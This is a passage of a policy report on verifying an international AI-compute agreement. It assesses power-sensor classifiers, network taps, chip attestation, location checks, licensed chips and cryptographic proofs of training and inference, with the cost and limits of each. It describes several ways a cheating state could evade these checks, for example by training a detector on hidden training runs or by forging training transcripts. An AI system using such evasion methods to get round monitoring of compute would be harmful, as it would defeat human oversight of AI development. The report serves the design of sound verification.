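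Later studies included operators who cheat. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from sensors built into the chips, and its data included 59 training jobs disguised as other work. The method detected the hardest disguise only 43% of the time. A state could also fake the readings, because they pass through software that it controls.

To avoid that software, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 chip. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings of models that were not in its training data. They then tried four disguises, testing each on a classifier trained only on the other three. The classifiers detected three of the disguises at least 99% of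 the time. The fourth, which updates only a small part of a model and spends most of its time on inference, was detected 48% to 88% of the time. A rule that looked for the dip during updates raised detection to at least 98%.

The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. A 58-day run would then take 81 to 189 days, giving inspectors more time to notice it.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a chip was doing its declared work. The software learned only from recordings of an H200's supply current during declared inference and idling, and flagged anything that looked different. It detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

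This test begins to supply the false-alarm rates that Ansari found missing, but it involved one chip and a small model. At that rate, a site with 50,000 chips would have about 5,700 false alarms an hour. The Verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips behaving unusually at the same time, as they would in a large training run.

Kimpson also found a way to defeat the method without raising any alarms. If the Prover secretly trains a model while the Verifier is recording normal work, the software can learn to accept training as normal. Adding 18 short stretches of training to 340 of declared work completely hid the most difficult case, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. The tests also didn't cover a site that openly trains one model while secretly training another, which the reference agreement makes possible.

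The Verifier can also measure how much data moves between servers without reading it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on two servers with four chips in total. In one comparison, training sent about a gigabyte per second between the servers, while inference sent about 10 kilobytes per second. They propose a cap of one megabyte per second, which would make large-scale training impractically slow. They also tried a training method in which the servers exchange data only occasionally. This cut the total data sent from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still far above the cap.

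Their monitor ran on the Prover's machines, so the Prover could easily fake the monitor's reports. They warn that reinforcement learning might fit under the cap. In the reference agreement, a cap would suit sites that the Prover declares as inference-only, because at other sites it would also block permitted training.

### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

Most of this evidence comes from testing individual parts, often on a single chip, but two companies are now trying to combine the parts into working systems. Amodo, which hosted the H200 in both power-cable experiments, is building a recomputation system with network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s. Its announcement, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, includes no measurements from the pilot.

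Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes Lucid's first system, which uses two servers with eight H100s each inside a government-funded research institute. The system combines power readings and network monitoring with attestation from the chips to check where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they are running. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%. The institute's red team will try to fake power readings, route data around the monitors and tamper with the hardware, and Lucid does not get to review the test plan in advance.

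The project is due to last 18 months, and Lucid has not yet reported any red-team results. Lucid describes the system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says that nobody has solved scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also reports Amodo's assessment that, across the whole field, the algorithms have improved a lot, but work on securing the recomputation servers and checking that taps are properly installed is not on track, and red-teaming of recomputation has not started.

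### The four cheats with devices installed

These devices would help most in detecting an undeclared run at a declared site. To hide one, the Prover would have to invent 58 days of customer traffic that passed random recomputation and keep the chips' power use consistent with inference. If the system worked as designed, the Verifier would probably catch the run. The system requires devices on every declared cluster and guards who can rule out hidden cables and radios, and no one has yet tested such a system at the scale of 50,000 chips.

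Power sensors would also make it harder to tell large lies about a declared training run, because they would record how long the chips were busy. To detect smaller lies, the Verifier would need to re-run parts of the training, which is the basis of proof of training. The Verifier could check whether the Prover had submitted a different model for testing by asking it to show that the submitted model matches the hashes the network tap recorded as the model left the cluster.

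The devices do almost nothing about hidden sites. A tap records only the traffic on the cable it is attached to, and technicians can't attach one in a building that the Verifier doesn't know about. Even if all 1,000,000 declared chips passed every check, another 10,000 could be training a model somewhere else. The devices would also miss new chips that the Prover diverts before they reach a declared site. Taps could make it harder to copy a model from a declared site to a hidden one, but the Prover could train a new one there from scratch. A Prover that expected the taps to work would have more reason to put its secret run in an undeclared building, so the Verifier would still need satellite analysts, sales records and challenge visits.

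## Attestation by the chips themselves

In the fourth stage, attestation, the chip supplies signed evidence about itself, whereas taps and power sensors observe it from outside. Baker and colleagues think that features built into the chips could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any other check. They also expect severe security problems, including whether a state can trust the companies that supply the chips.

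### One attestation, step by step

Companies that rent computers in the cloud already use attestation to check a machine before they send it secret data. Nvidia defines it as cryptographically verifying claims about hardware and software. Suppose the Verifier wants to check one H100 at a declared site:

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a private key, a secret number unique to that chip, into its fuses. According to Edgeless Systems, a company that sells confidential-computing software, Nvidia also issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the chip can produce one.
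2. When the chip starts, it hashes its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The Verifier sends a fresh random number as a challenge.
4. The chip adds this number to its measurements and signs the whole reply with its private key.
5. The Verifier checks the signature and the random number, and confirms that Nvidia has not revoked the certificate. It then compares the measurements with the approved values that Nvidia publishes for each version of its software.

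The random number prevents the operator from recording a good reply in January and sending it again in March.

If everything matches, the Verifier knows that a genuine chip was running approved firmware and an approved driver when it replied. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the contents of a verified report, mainly the chip's model and identity, its software versions, whether the measurements match, whether the chip accepts only signed software at startup, and whether its debugging functions are on. The list has no entry for the job the chip is doing, the number of operations, the customer or the building.

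### What a valid reply leaves open

An approved driver runs whatever program the operator gives it, including an undeclared 58-day training run. For attestation to enforce the reference agreement, engineers would have to write software that records or blocks such runs, and both sides would have to examine it and approve its hash. Attestation could then confirm that each chip was running the approved software. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved how a Verifier that trusts the system software can work out which job a chip is doing, since the Prover may have disguised the code.

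A reply also describes the chip only at the moment it sends the reply. Suppose the Verifier challenges every chip once a day at a known time. If the operators need ten minutes to load the approved software, reply and return to the secret run, they lose 0.7% of the day. The Verifier should therefore send challenges at random times and require a reply within seconds, before anyone can restart the chip.

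Some chips will not reply, a few of them for innocent reasons. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 0.45% a year, a fleet of 1,000,000 chips would have about 4,500 failures annually. If each repair took two weeks, roughly 170 chips would be broken at any time. A Prover could not plausibly explain 10,000 silent chips as breakdowns, but it could say they were in storage. The treaty should require silent chips to be kept in a sealed room where inspectors can count them.

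The Verifier must also trust the chips' maker, and in a mutual agreement each side has a different reason for doubt. When China checks the American fleet, it has to accept certificates from an American company, which the US government could order to certify a key held in a simulator rather than a chip. When the United States checks Nvidia chips in China, it may trust the signatures, but China has to wonder what else the chips can do. The positions are reversed for chips designed in China. Baker and colleagues suggest open designs that both sides can examine, and scans that compare a finished chip with its published design. Both still need research, and even the best scans may be unable to detect the altered impurities that researchers have already used to sabotage a chip.

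### Confidential computing on present chips

The owner of a server can normally read everything in its memory. Confidential computing prevents this. The server's main processor sets aside a protected environment that the owner can't read, and the AI chip blocks outside access to part of its own memory. The processor and the chip encrypt the data that passes between them. People can use attestation to check which code will process a secret before they send it in.

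OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with private data, demonstrated one use of this with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The Institute acted as a tester that does not want to reveal its questions, and Anthropic acted as a developer that does not want to hand over its model. They ran the questions on the model inside a protected environment that released only the agreed results.

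In the reference agreement, the same procedure would help against a Prover that submits the wrong model for testing. The code in the protected environment could hash the model before testing it, so each score would come with a model identifier. If the identifier matched the one in the declaration, the Verifier would know it had tested the declared model without seeing it. Confidential computing can also create signed records during training, which would help prove which run produced the model.

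The demonstration showed that two parties could follow the procedure, but it was far smaller than a training run and did not test whether the hardware would withstand an owner determined to cheat. The sources cited in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) described confidential computing on AI chips as limited to one chip at a time. Intel now lists attestation for several chips together, on both the H100 and the newer B200. A run on 50,000 chips involves 6,250 eight-chip servers, and running a cluster of that size in protected mode is much harder than supporting a type of chip.

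Intel also describes a protected AI chip as an extension of the main processor's protected environment, so the Verifier has to trust the makers of both chips.

Confidential computing hides data from everyone outside the protected environment, including inspectors. Commercial customers value this secrecy, but it would hide a secret training run just as effectively as an honest customer's work, unless the Verifier had approved the code inside. A treaty that required protected mode without also controlling the code could make cheating easier.

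### Location from signal delay

The Verifier can also use a signed reply to limit where a chip could be. It sends the challenge from a server at a known location, called a landmark, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so:

maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A signal can travel at most 3,000 km in a 10-millisecond round trip, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. It is probably closer, because the chip needs some of that time to sign its reply and light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The fibre speed alone would reduce the limit to 1,000 km. But a Prover might have a radio link that is faster than fibre, so the Verifier should rely on the 1,500 km limit.

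A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. A slow reply shows very little, because the operator can delay it to make the chip seem farther away.

Even the 1,500 km limit can be useful for export controls. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China, which is almost 2,000 km away at its nearest point. The same limit is nearly useless for the reference agreement, because the Verifier needs to know which building the chip is in. A circle with a radius of 1,500 km covers about 7 million square kilometres, roughly three-quarters of China's area.

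More landmarks would narrow down the chip's location, because it must be where all their circles overlap. Ansari quotes an estimate that a network of several dozen would cost less than $1 million over several years. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A Prover could therefore move 10,000 listed chips to a building 10 km from their declared site, and they would still appear to be in the right place.

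Inspectors could get a tighter limit by putting a sealed landmark in each data hall. At that distance the delay is a few millionths of a second, so the Verifier would need to know almost exactly how long the chip takes to reply. An uncertainty of a tenth of a millisecond in that time adds 15 km to the possible distance. The chip would probably need a special circuit that always takes the same time to reply.

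The timing of a reply also shows only where the signing key is. If the Prover could copy the key out of a chip, a small computer beside the landmark could reply while the chip ran elsewhere. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

### Chips that count or stop

The most ambitious designs would build the agreement's rules into the chip. Ansari compares three ways to count a chip's operations.

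The cheapest design uses the performance counters already built into chips such as the H100 for debugging. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a cheater, because software can access the counters. It also conflicts with confidential computing, since the H100 turns off the counters in protected mode so that they don't leak information about customers' work.

The second design, by the researcher Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a circuit that the chip needs and holds an allowance of computation, which goes down as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the circuit fails. To renew the allowance, the operator loads a licence, a signed message that each block checks for itself. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. A cheater would have to defeat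 many blocks, but no enclosure protects them.

The third design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), puts the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can count operations, hash the training data and sign a record of the work. If someone breaks into the enclosure, it erases its keys or permanently disables the chip. The design is flexible because its rules are software that the parties can change later.

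For the reference agreement, the Verifier has to know which chips worked together and on which model, as well as how many operations they did. The whole fleet does 10²⁶ operations in under three days of ordinary work, so operation counts alone can't identify a run at the threshold. If 50,000 chips each report 2 × 10²¹ operations over 58 days, the total equals that of such a run, but the chips might have been serving thousands of unrelated customers. FlexHEG could in principle supply the missing information because its guarantee processor observes the data as well as the number of operations.

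FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to be less secure and to enforce only simpler rules. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through a second processor would slow the chip down. Baker and colleagues group FlexHEG with network taps because some versions could sit beside existing chips, although the strongest would need new hardware around the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, not counting the years needed to replace older chips.

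Unlike any check in the earlier stages, a licence can make a hidden site useless even if nobody finds it. Under one scheme Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal speed. At that speed, 10,000 hidden chips would need about 79 years instead of 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. The Verifier would approve new licences only for chips that inspectors had recently found at declared sites.

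The length of the licence matters, because a chip that disappears the day after a renewal keeps working until the licence expires. A run at the threshold takes 2.9 million chip-days, so a Prover would have to divert this many chips to finish in time:

| Length of licence | Chips needed to finish before it expires |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 97,000 |
| 90 days | 32,000 |
| 180 days | 16,000 |
| 365 days | 7,900 |

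Short licences would make diversion much harder, but if both governments had to sign every renewal, either could shut down its rival's data centres within a month by refusing. FlexHEG's designers suggest requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments, which works better with ten states than with two. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules. A state might accept a chip that only counts and reports, but the Verifier would then lose the advantage over hidden sites.

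### When the owner is the attacker

Commercial confidential computing protects a customer from hackers and from a cloud company's own staff. The cloud company has a strong incentive to help, because it would lose customers if they caught it breaking into its own machines.

In an AI agreement, the state that may want to cheat also controls the building that houses the chips. Its engineers can ruin a hundred chips in a laboratory while they learn to break the protections, then use what they learned on 10,000 more. They can also practise on chips the state bought before the agreement began. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have already defeated current protections. A protection that costs $1 million to break may be good enough for a bank's data, but a government that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres could easily afford to break it.

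The damage depends on whether the attacker steals a key or finds a flaw in the chip's design. If every chip has its own key, stealing one lets the Prover impersonate only one chip, so it would need 10,000 keys to hide 10,000 missing chips. An attack that exploits a design flaw might work on every chip of that model. Makers can fix only some flaws with new software. Ansari notes that if someone breaks an encryption method built into the hardware, the owner has to replace the hardware.

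Ansari describes the gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state as substantial but narrowing.

### Tamper evidence

A tamper-proof chip would protect the secrets stored on it no matter what its owner did to it, but nobody knows how to build one that would reliably withstand a state. Ansari argues for a lower standard, tamper evidence, similar to what the IAEA uses. The Prover may be able to open the chip, but doing so would leave a mark that an inspector can find. For example, the enclosure might have a coating with a random pattern, which inspectors photograph when the chip arrives and check against the photograph on later visits.

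Tamper evidence works only if someone inspects the chips, so attestation then depends on the inspections of the second stage. If the Prover opened 10,000 of its 1,000,000 chips, 300 random checks would again have about a 95% chance of finding one, provided inspectors could recognise the damage. If the Prover needed to open only 100 chips to find a flaw that worked on all the others, the same 300 checks would have about a 3% chance of finding one of those 100. Tamper evidence is therefore good protection against attacks that require opening every chip, but not against an attack that needs to succeed only once.

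Accidents as well as tampering will trigger an enclosure that destroys its own keys. If accidents did this to one chip in a thousand each year, the Prover would lose 1,000 of its million working chips and could use such accidents to explain some missing ones. The treaty should require the owner to keep the disabled chips until an inspector has seen them, as with scrapped chips in the first stage.

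### Chip tracking in December 2026

Most of the practical work on locating chips comes from US efforts to stop smuggling to China. The main bill, the Chip Security Act, was still not law in early December. It would require the Commerce Department to mandate some way of following advanced AI chips after export, either by tracking their location or by monitoring inventories, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes his approval as the last one needed to attach the bills. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so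 the measure has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the text.

The draft allows weaker checks than timing a signal. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), inspections or assurances from companies would also satisfy it. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking.

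Nvidia already has software for this purpose, called Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware reported that it was optional when Nvidia first described it in 2025. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

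A program that the operator installs on its servers sends data about the chips to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location from this data and from signal delay. For attestation, the chip's signed measurements go to an Nvidia service, which returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia says these checks run daily or on demand.

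Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, equivalent to about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in the worldwide count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

*Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* reports that Chinese authorities have accused Nvidia of putting backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips and services, which the company denies. The accusation matters for an agreement whether or not it is true, because a location check controlled by an American company and audited by the US government is what China would least want in its data centres, and a chip that stops working without a licence has a built-in kill switch.

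The American measures would also do little to help verify a treaty between the United States and China. The Chip Security Act applies to chips sent abroad, so it would give China no information about the chips in American data centres. Fleet Intelligence can attest only Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and another of the three bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The H200, which Washington still allows into China case by case, is older, and Fleet Intelligence can monitor it but not attest it. If the bans push China towards its own chips, American inspectors would have to rely on keys that Chinese factories had installed.

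### The four cheats with attesting chips

| Cheat | Present chips | Purpose-built chips, if they resist tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden site | Missed, because unlisted chips never have to reply | Prevented if the chips need licences, otherwise missed |
| Diverted new chips | Location checks may catch chips sent abroad, but not chips moved to a nearby building | Probably prevented if new chips need a licence before they work |
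| Undeclared run at a declared site | Missed, because the approved driver allows it | Probably caught |
| Falsely described run | Protected testing can catch a substituted model, but not a false operation count | Probably caught |

Today's chips therefore add much less to verification than the word "attestation" might suggest. They can confirm that 50,000 genuine chips are switched on and running approved software, which makes it much harder to pass off replica servers as real. Taps and power sensors would still be better at detecting what those chips are doing.

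Security features built into new chips could deal with all four cheats, but only on the chips that have them. A Prover that knew licences were coming could set aside 10,000 ordinary H100s beforehand and run them at full speed in a hidden building. It could also make chips without the security blocks in its own factory. To prevent this, the Verifier would have to account for the older chips before they were hidden and keep inspectors at the factories.

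## Cryptographic proofs of training and inference

Attesting chips can confirm which software is installed, and taps and power sensors give some idea of what it is doing. The last stage adds evidence about the computation itself, whether a training run or a single answer. The Verifier can check this evidence without seeing the model's weights or data.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model, presents the first detailed scheme of this kind for AI agreements. Most later designs keep its basic structure.

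### Training transcripts

During training, each chip holds part of the model in its memory, and the weights there change with every update. Shavit uses them as a fingerprint of the run:

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's firmware pauses the chip, copies the weights to the Prover's storage and hashes them. The chip keeps the hash. If the timing were predictable, the Prover could swap in innocent weights just before each snapshot.
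2. The Prover keeps a training transcript of every run. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model received it, and complete copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. The Verifier receives only hashes of these.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of all the chips the Prover owns. They look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the Prover must produce a transcript that accounts for it.
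5. The Verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. Inside a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, computers load the first checkpoint, repeat the training up to the second and compare the results. Hardware noise makes exact repetition difficult, so the check tolerates small differences.
6. If the transcript passes, programs in the same cluster check it against the agreement, for example by adding up the operations.

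Shavit also calculates how many chips inspectors must examine. Snapshots from before a run crosses the limit do not prove a violation, so the calculation covers runs that continue well past it. To have a 90% chance of catching a run that continues for 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations past the limit, inspectors need to examine about 60 chips a year in a fleet of 100,000, or 6,000 in a fleet of 10 million. They would need to examine about 600 a year in one side's fleet under the reference agreement.

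Re-running the segments between checkpoints could take much longer than inspecting the chips. Suppose 50,000 chips train a model with 405 billion weights for 58 days, and the trusted cluster has 1,000 chips of the same type. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes up 810 gigabytes. As in a chip count, 300 random checks will usually find at least one false segment if 1% are false.

| Time between checkpoints | Storage for the weights | Time to re-run 300 segments |
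|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 petabytes | 625 days |
| 10 minutes | 6.8 petabytes | 104 days |
| 1 minute | 68 petabytes | 10 days |

The parties should require frequent checkpoints, since hard drives are cheap compared with AI chips. Re-running training from a checkpoint usually also requires extra numbers that the training software keeps for each weight, and saving them would multiply the storage needed several times.

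A forger may need only one false segment, where the transcript jumps from an innocent model to the secret one. With checkpoints every minute, there are about 83,500 segments, so 300 random checks would almost certainly miss it. The Verifier should always include the segments where the weights change most.

### Forged transcripts

Shavit adapted the re-running step from proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues designed in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model. That method assumes a forger who has the finished model but not the original training record. But in an AI agreement, the Prover has the genuine transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the run. By 2023, other researchers had produced forgeries that passed the original proof-of-learning check. Shavit describes the available methods as heuristic, meaning nobody has proved that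 forging a transcript is hard.

A developer could cheat by reporting a long training run as many short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights that a public formula generates from a short seed, so that a partly trained model could not be passed off as an untrained one.

An agreement could also require the Prover to commit to its settings and data before the run. At that point it can't know which weights the chips will record, so it can't design a false transcript to match them. This works for a fixed collection of text but is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run.

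The tolerance for small differences also gives a forger some room to cheat. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (June 2026), proposes removing that room by making training exactly repeatable. They put the loss of training speed at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Many larger models split each layer across several chips. For these, exact repetition with the settings now available would reduce the bandwidth for exchanging results between chips by 64% to 89%. The paper proposes new software for this case.

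If the Prover's own machines produce every hash, the Prover can invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. To prevent this, one design adds a network tap, independent of the Prover, that hashes the traffic between servers during training. The record must later reproduce that traffic.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Shavit's method requires the Prover to bring its model and data into a cluster shared with a rival. With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover can keep both on its own systems and send only the proof.

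These proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the Prover multiplies tables A and B, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and reports the result as C. Repeating the work in the ordinary way takes 10¹² multiplications. The Verifier can instead choose a random column of 10,000 numbers, r, and check that

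A × (B × r) = C × r

This check takes only 3 × 10⁸ multiplications. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. With random numbers from a range of 2 billion, a wrong C has at most a 1 in 2 billion chance of passing. The Prover must commit to C before it learns r. Otherwise, it could choose an error that r doesn't reveal.

Here the Verifier sees all three tables. In a zero-knowledge proof they stay hidden:

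1. The Prover writes down every number in the computation and encodes the list so that changing one number changes most of the encoded version. It then commits to the result with hashes.
2. The Verifier sends random challenges. In practice, both sides can derive these from the hashes, so that anyone can check the proof later without a live exchange.
3. The Prover answers with a few combinations of its numbers, mixed with random ones so that the answers reveal nothing about the originals.
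4. The Verifier checks that the answers fit together. An honest Prover always passes, and a Prover with a false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

### What proofs cost in 2026

Proofs of inference have become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proved the processing of 4,096 tokens, all but 16 of them from the prompt, by Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia chip, about 50 times as long as the processing, and cost 6.4 cents. Per weight and token, the system is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, a 2024 system. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds with a 7-billion-weight model.

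Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with AI pacing requirements as a possible use. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion weights, about 16 billion of which are used for each token, and processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100. By default, each proof confirms only the one token that follows a 1,024-token text. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) puts the overhead at 71 to 93 times the normal processing time.

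If proving a computation takes 50 times as much compute as the computation itself, a fleet that proved everything it did could spend only about 2% of its time serving customers. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 5% to the fleet's compute use, which a state might accept. The Prover would have to commit to all its answers before the Verifier picked which ones to check.

Training is much harder to prove than inference, because each step also involves calculating and applying changes to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. Fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model, is easier to prove if only a small set of added weights changes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for this method,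 and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which takes about 250 seconds with a 13-billion-weight model.

| Work proved | Model size | Proving time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference on 4,096 tokens (Sable) | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds | About 50 times |
| Inference (FlashProve) | 400 billion weights, 16 billion per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 71 to 93 times |
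| One step of limited fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds | Not given |
| One full training step (Kaizen) | Small image network | About 15 minutes | Not given |
| A complete frontier training run | Hundreds of billions of weights | Never done | Estimated at 500,000 times |

The last estimate comes from Baker and colleagues. One side's fleet in the reference agreement could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2.9 days. At that overhead, the same fleet would need about 4,000 years to prove the run.

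Their estimate predates this year's systems and may now be too pessimistic. A model does about two operations per weight for each token, so Sable proves roughly 3 × 10¹² operations a second. If proving a training operation took as little compute as proving an inference operation, which nobody has shown, proving a run at the threshold would still take a million of Solberg's chips more than a year.

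### Proving less than the whole run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by proving only the steps that the Verifier selects. Before training, the Prover commits to the model's design, its starting weights and the data. During training, the Prover's chips hash intermediate results at every step while the tap hashes the traffic. When the Verifier picks a step, the Prover repeats it and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the results match both sets of hashes. The proof covers the chips' actual arithmetic, including rounding.

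They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, and that a prototype would take about three years. They have not built the system, and their cost estimate leaves out producing the proofs. The first version would cover only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and would exclude reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres. It already could not cover FlashProve's 400-billion-weight model, so by the time the prototype is ready, it may be unable to prove the training runs that worry governments.

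Liang and colleagues prove how the finished model performs and leave out the training process. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. For a 13-billion-weight model, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, regardless of how long training had lasted. This was a test of the components, and a complete proof could take longer.

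Like protected testing on today's chips, such a proof would tie a safety-test score to the declared model, but it could not show how many operations the training took.

### Two routes to a neutral data centre

Checks take much less computing time if the computer doing the checking is allowed to see the data. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, committing to all the intermediate results took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM to generate a proof. However, checking a sample requires the Prover to reveal some of the model's weights and intermediate results. The Prover might agree to this if the check took place in a building from which neither side could remove data.

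Harack and colleagues propose such a building, a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. They describe two ways of using it for what they call verifiable confidential computing, in which a Prover shows that its computations followed the rules without exposing them. Both ways follow the same procedure:

1. While the Prover's chips are working, trusted hardware produces hash commitments to the code, weights and other data.
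2. The Verifier receives the commitments but none of the data.
3. Later, the Prover sends the data in encrypted form to the neutral data centre, where computers check that it matches the commitments.
4. Agreed tests run on the real data. They might repeat part of a training run, count its operations or measure what the model can do.
5. Only the results leave the building.

In the first route, the AI chips produce the commitments, using confidential-computing features that some already have. This could begin fairly soon, but it shares the weaknesses of attestation. In the second, network devices hash everything that enters or leaves a set of sealed enclosures around the servers. Harack and colleagues say that the cost and difficulty of installing these devices at scale are unknown.

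They also suggest running both routes at once, so that a Prover would have to defeat two unrelated kinds of hardware to present false data. With either route, inspectors would have to check the equipment, and monitoring would have to continue afterwards to rule out physical tampering and hidden cables.

The neutral data centre would be a major target for spies, because it would hold both countries' most valuable models. Harack and colleagues call for further research on a realistic plan for securing one. The parties would also have to decide where to put it, since a host that left the agreement could seize the building. Deleting each side's data as soon as the tests finish would limit the damage.

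The tests themselves could leak secrets. A program that claims to look for banned training data might really check whether the model uses a particular training method, and even a yes-or-no answer could be useful to a competitor. The Prover would want to read the program first, but the Verifier may want to keep parts of it secret so the Prover can't prepare for them. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations", further tests that check whether a test does what its owner claims, though they accept that meta-evaluations may never be perfect.

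### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a flawless proof covers only the computation that the Prover presents. Song notes that proofs of inference show that a company has a record that follows the rules, but not which chips did the work. Likewise, if a Prover submits valid proofs for all its declared training runs, the Verifier knows that those runs happened as described, but not that there were no others. The Prover could also copy a checkpoint from a declared run and continue training it elsewhere, and the proof of the original run would remain valid.

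Sable and FlashProve also don't prove exactly what companies serve to their customers. Ordinary chips round numbers in ways that are awkward to prove, so both systems use a version of the model that works in whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, this version and the original chose the same next token 86% of the time. A Prover could truthfully prove answers from the whole-number version while serving its customers something else, unless the agreement required it to serve the version it had proved.

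Song's alternative checks random samples of the original computation. At the default settings, a Prover can get just under half of the computation wrong without failing. Lowering that limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation.

Software errors are another risk. A computer has checked the mathematical proof that FlashProve's protocol works, but according to Solberg, the programs that implement it have only been tested. A mistake in the Verifier's program could lead the Verifier to accept a false proof, so each side should write its own software.

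Proofs also can't correct a badly chosen rule. If a Prover proves that a run used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, it has shown that the reference agreement did not require it to declare the run. The model may still be dangerous, and the risk from runs of that size grows as algorithms improve.

### The four cheats and the chip inventory

Proofs are most useful for detecting a false description of a training run. If the Prover reports 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations for a run that used four times as many, it has to forge a transcript that omits most of the training but still produces the same model. It also can't submit a different model for testing, because the proof identifies the model that the run produced. If the methods work as intended, this stage would give the Verifier better evidence about a declared run than any of the earlier stages.

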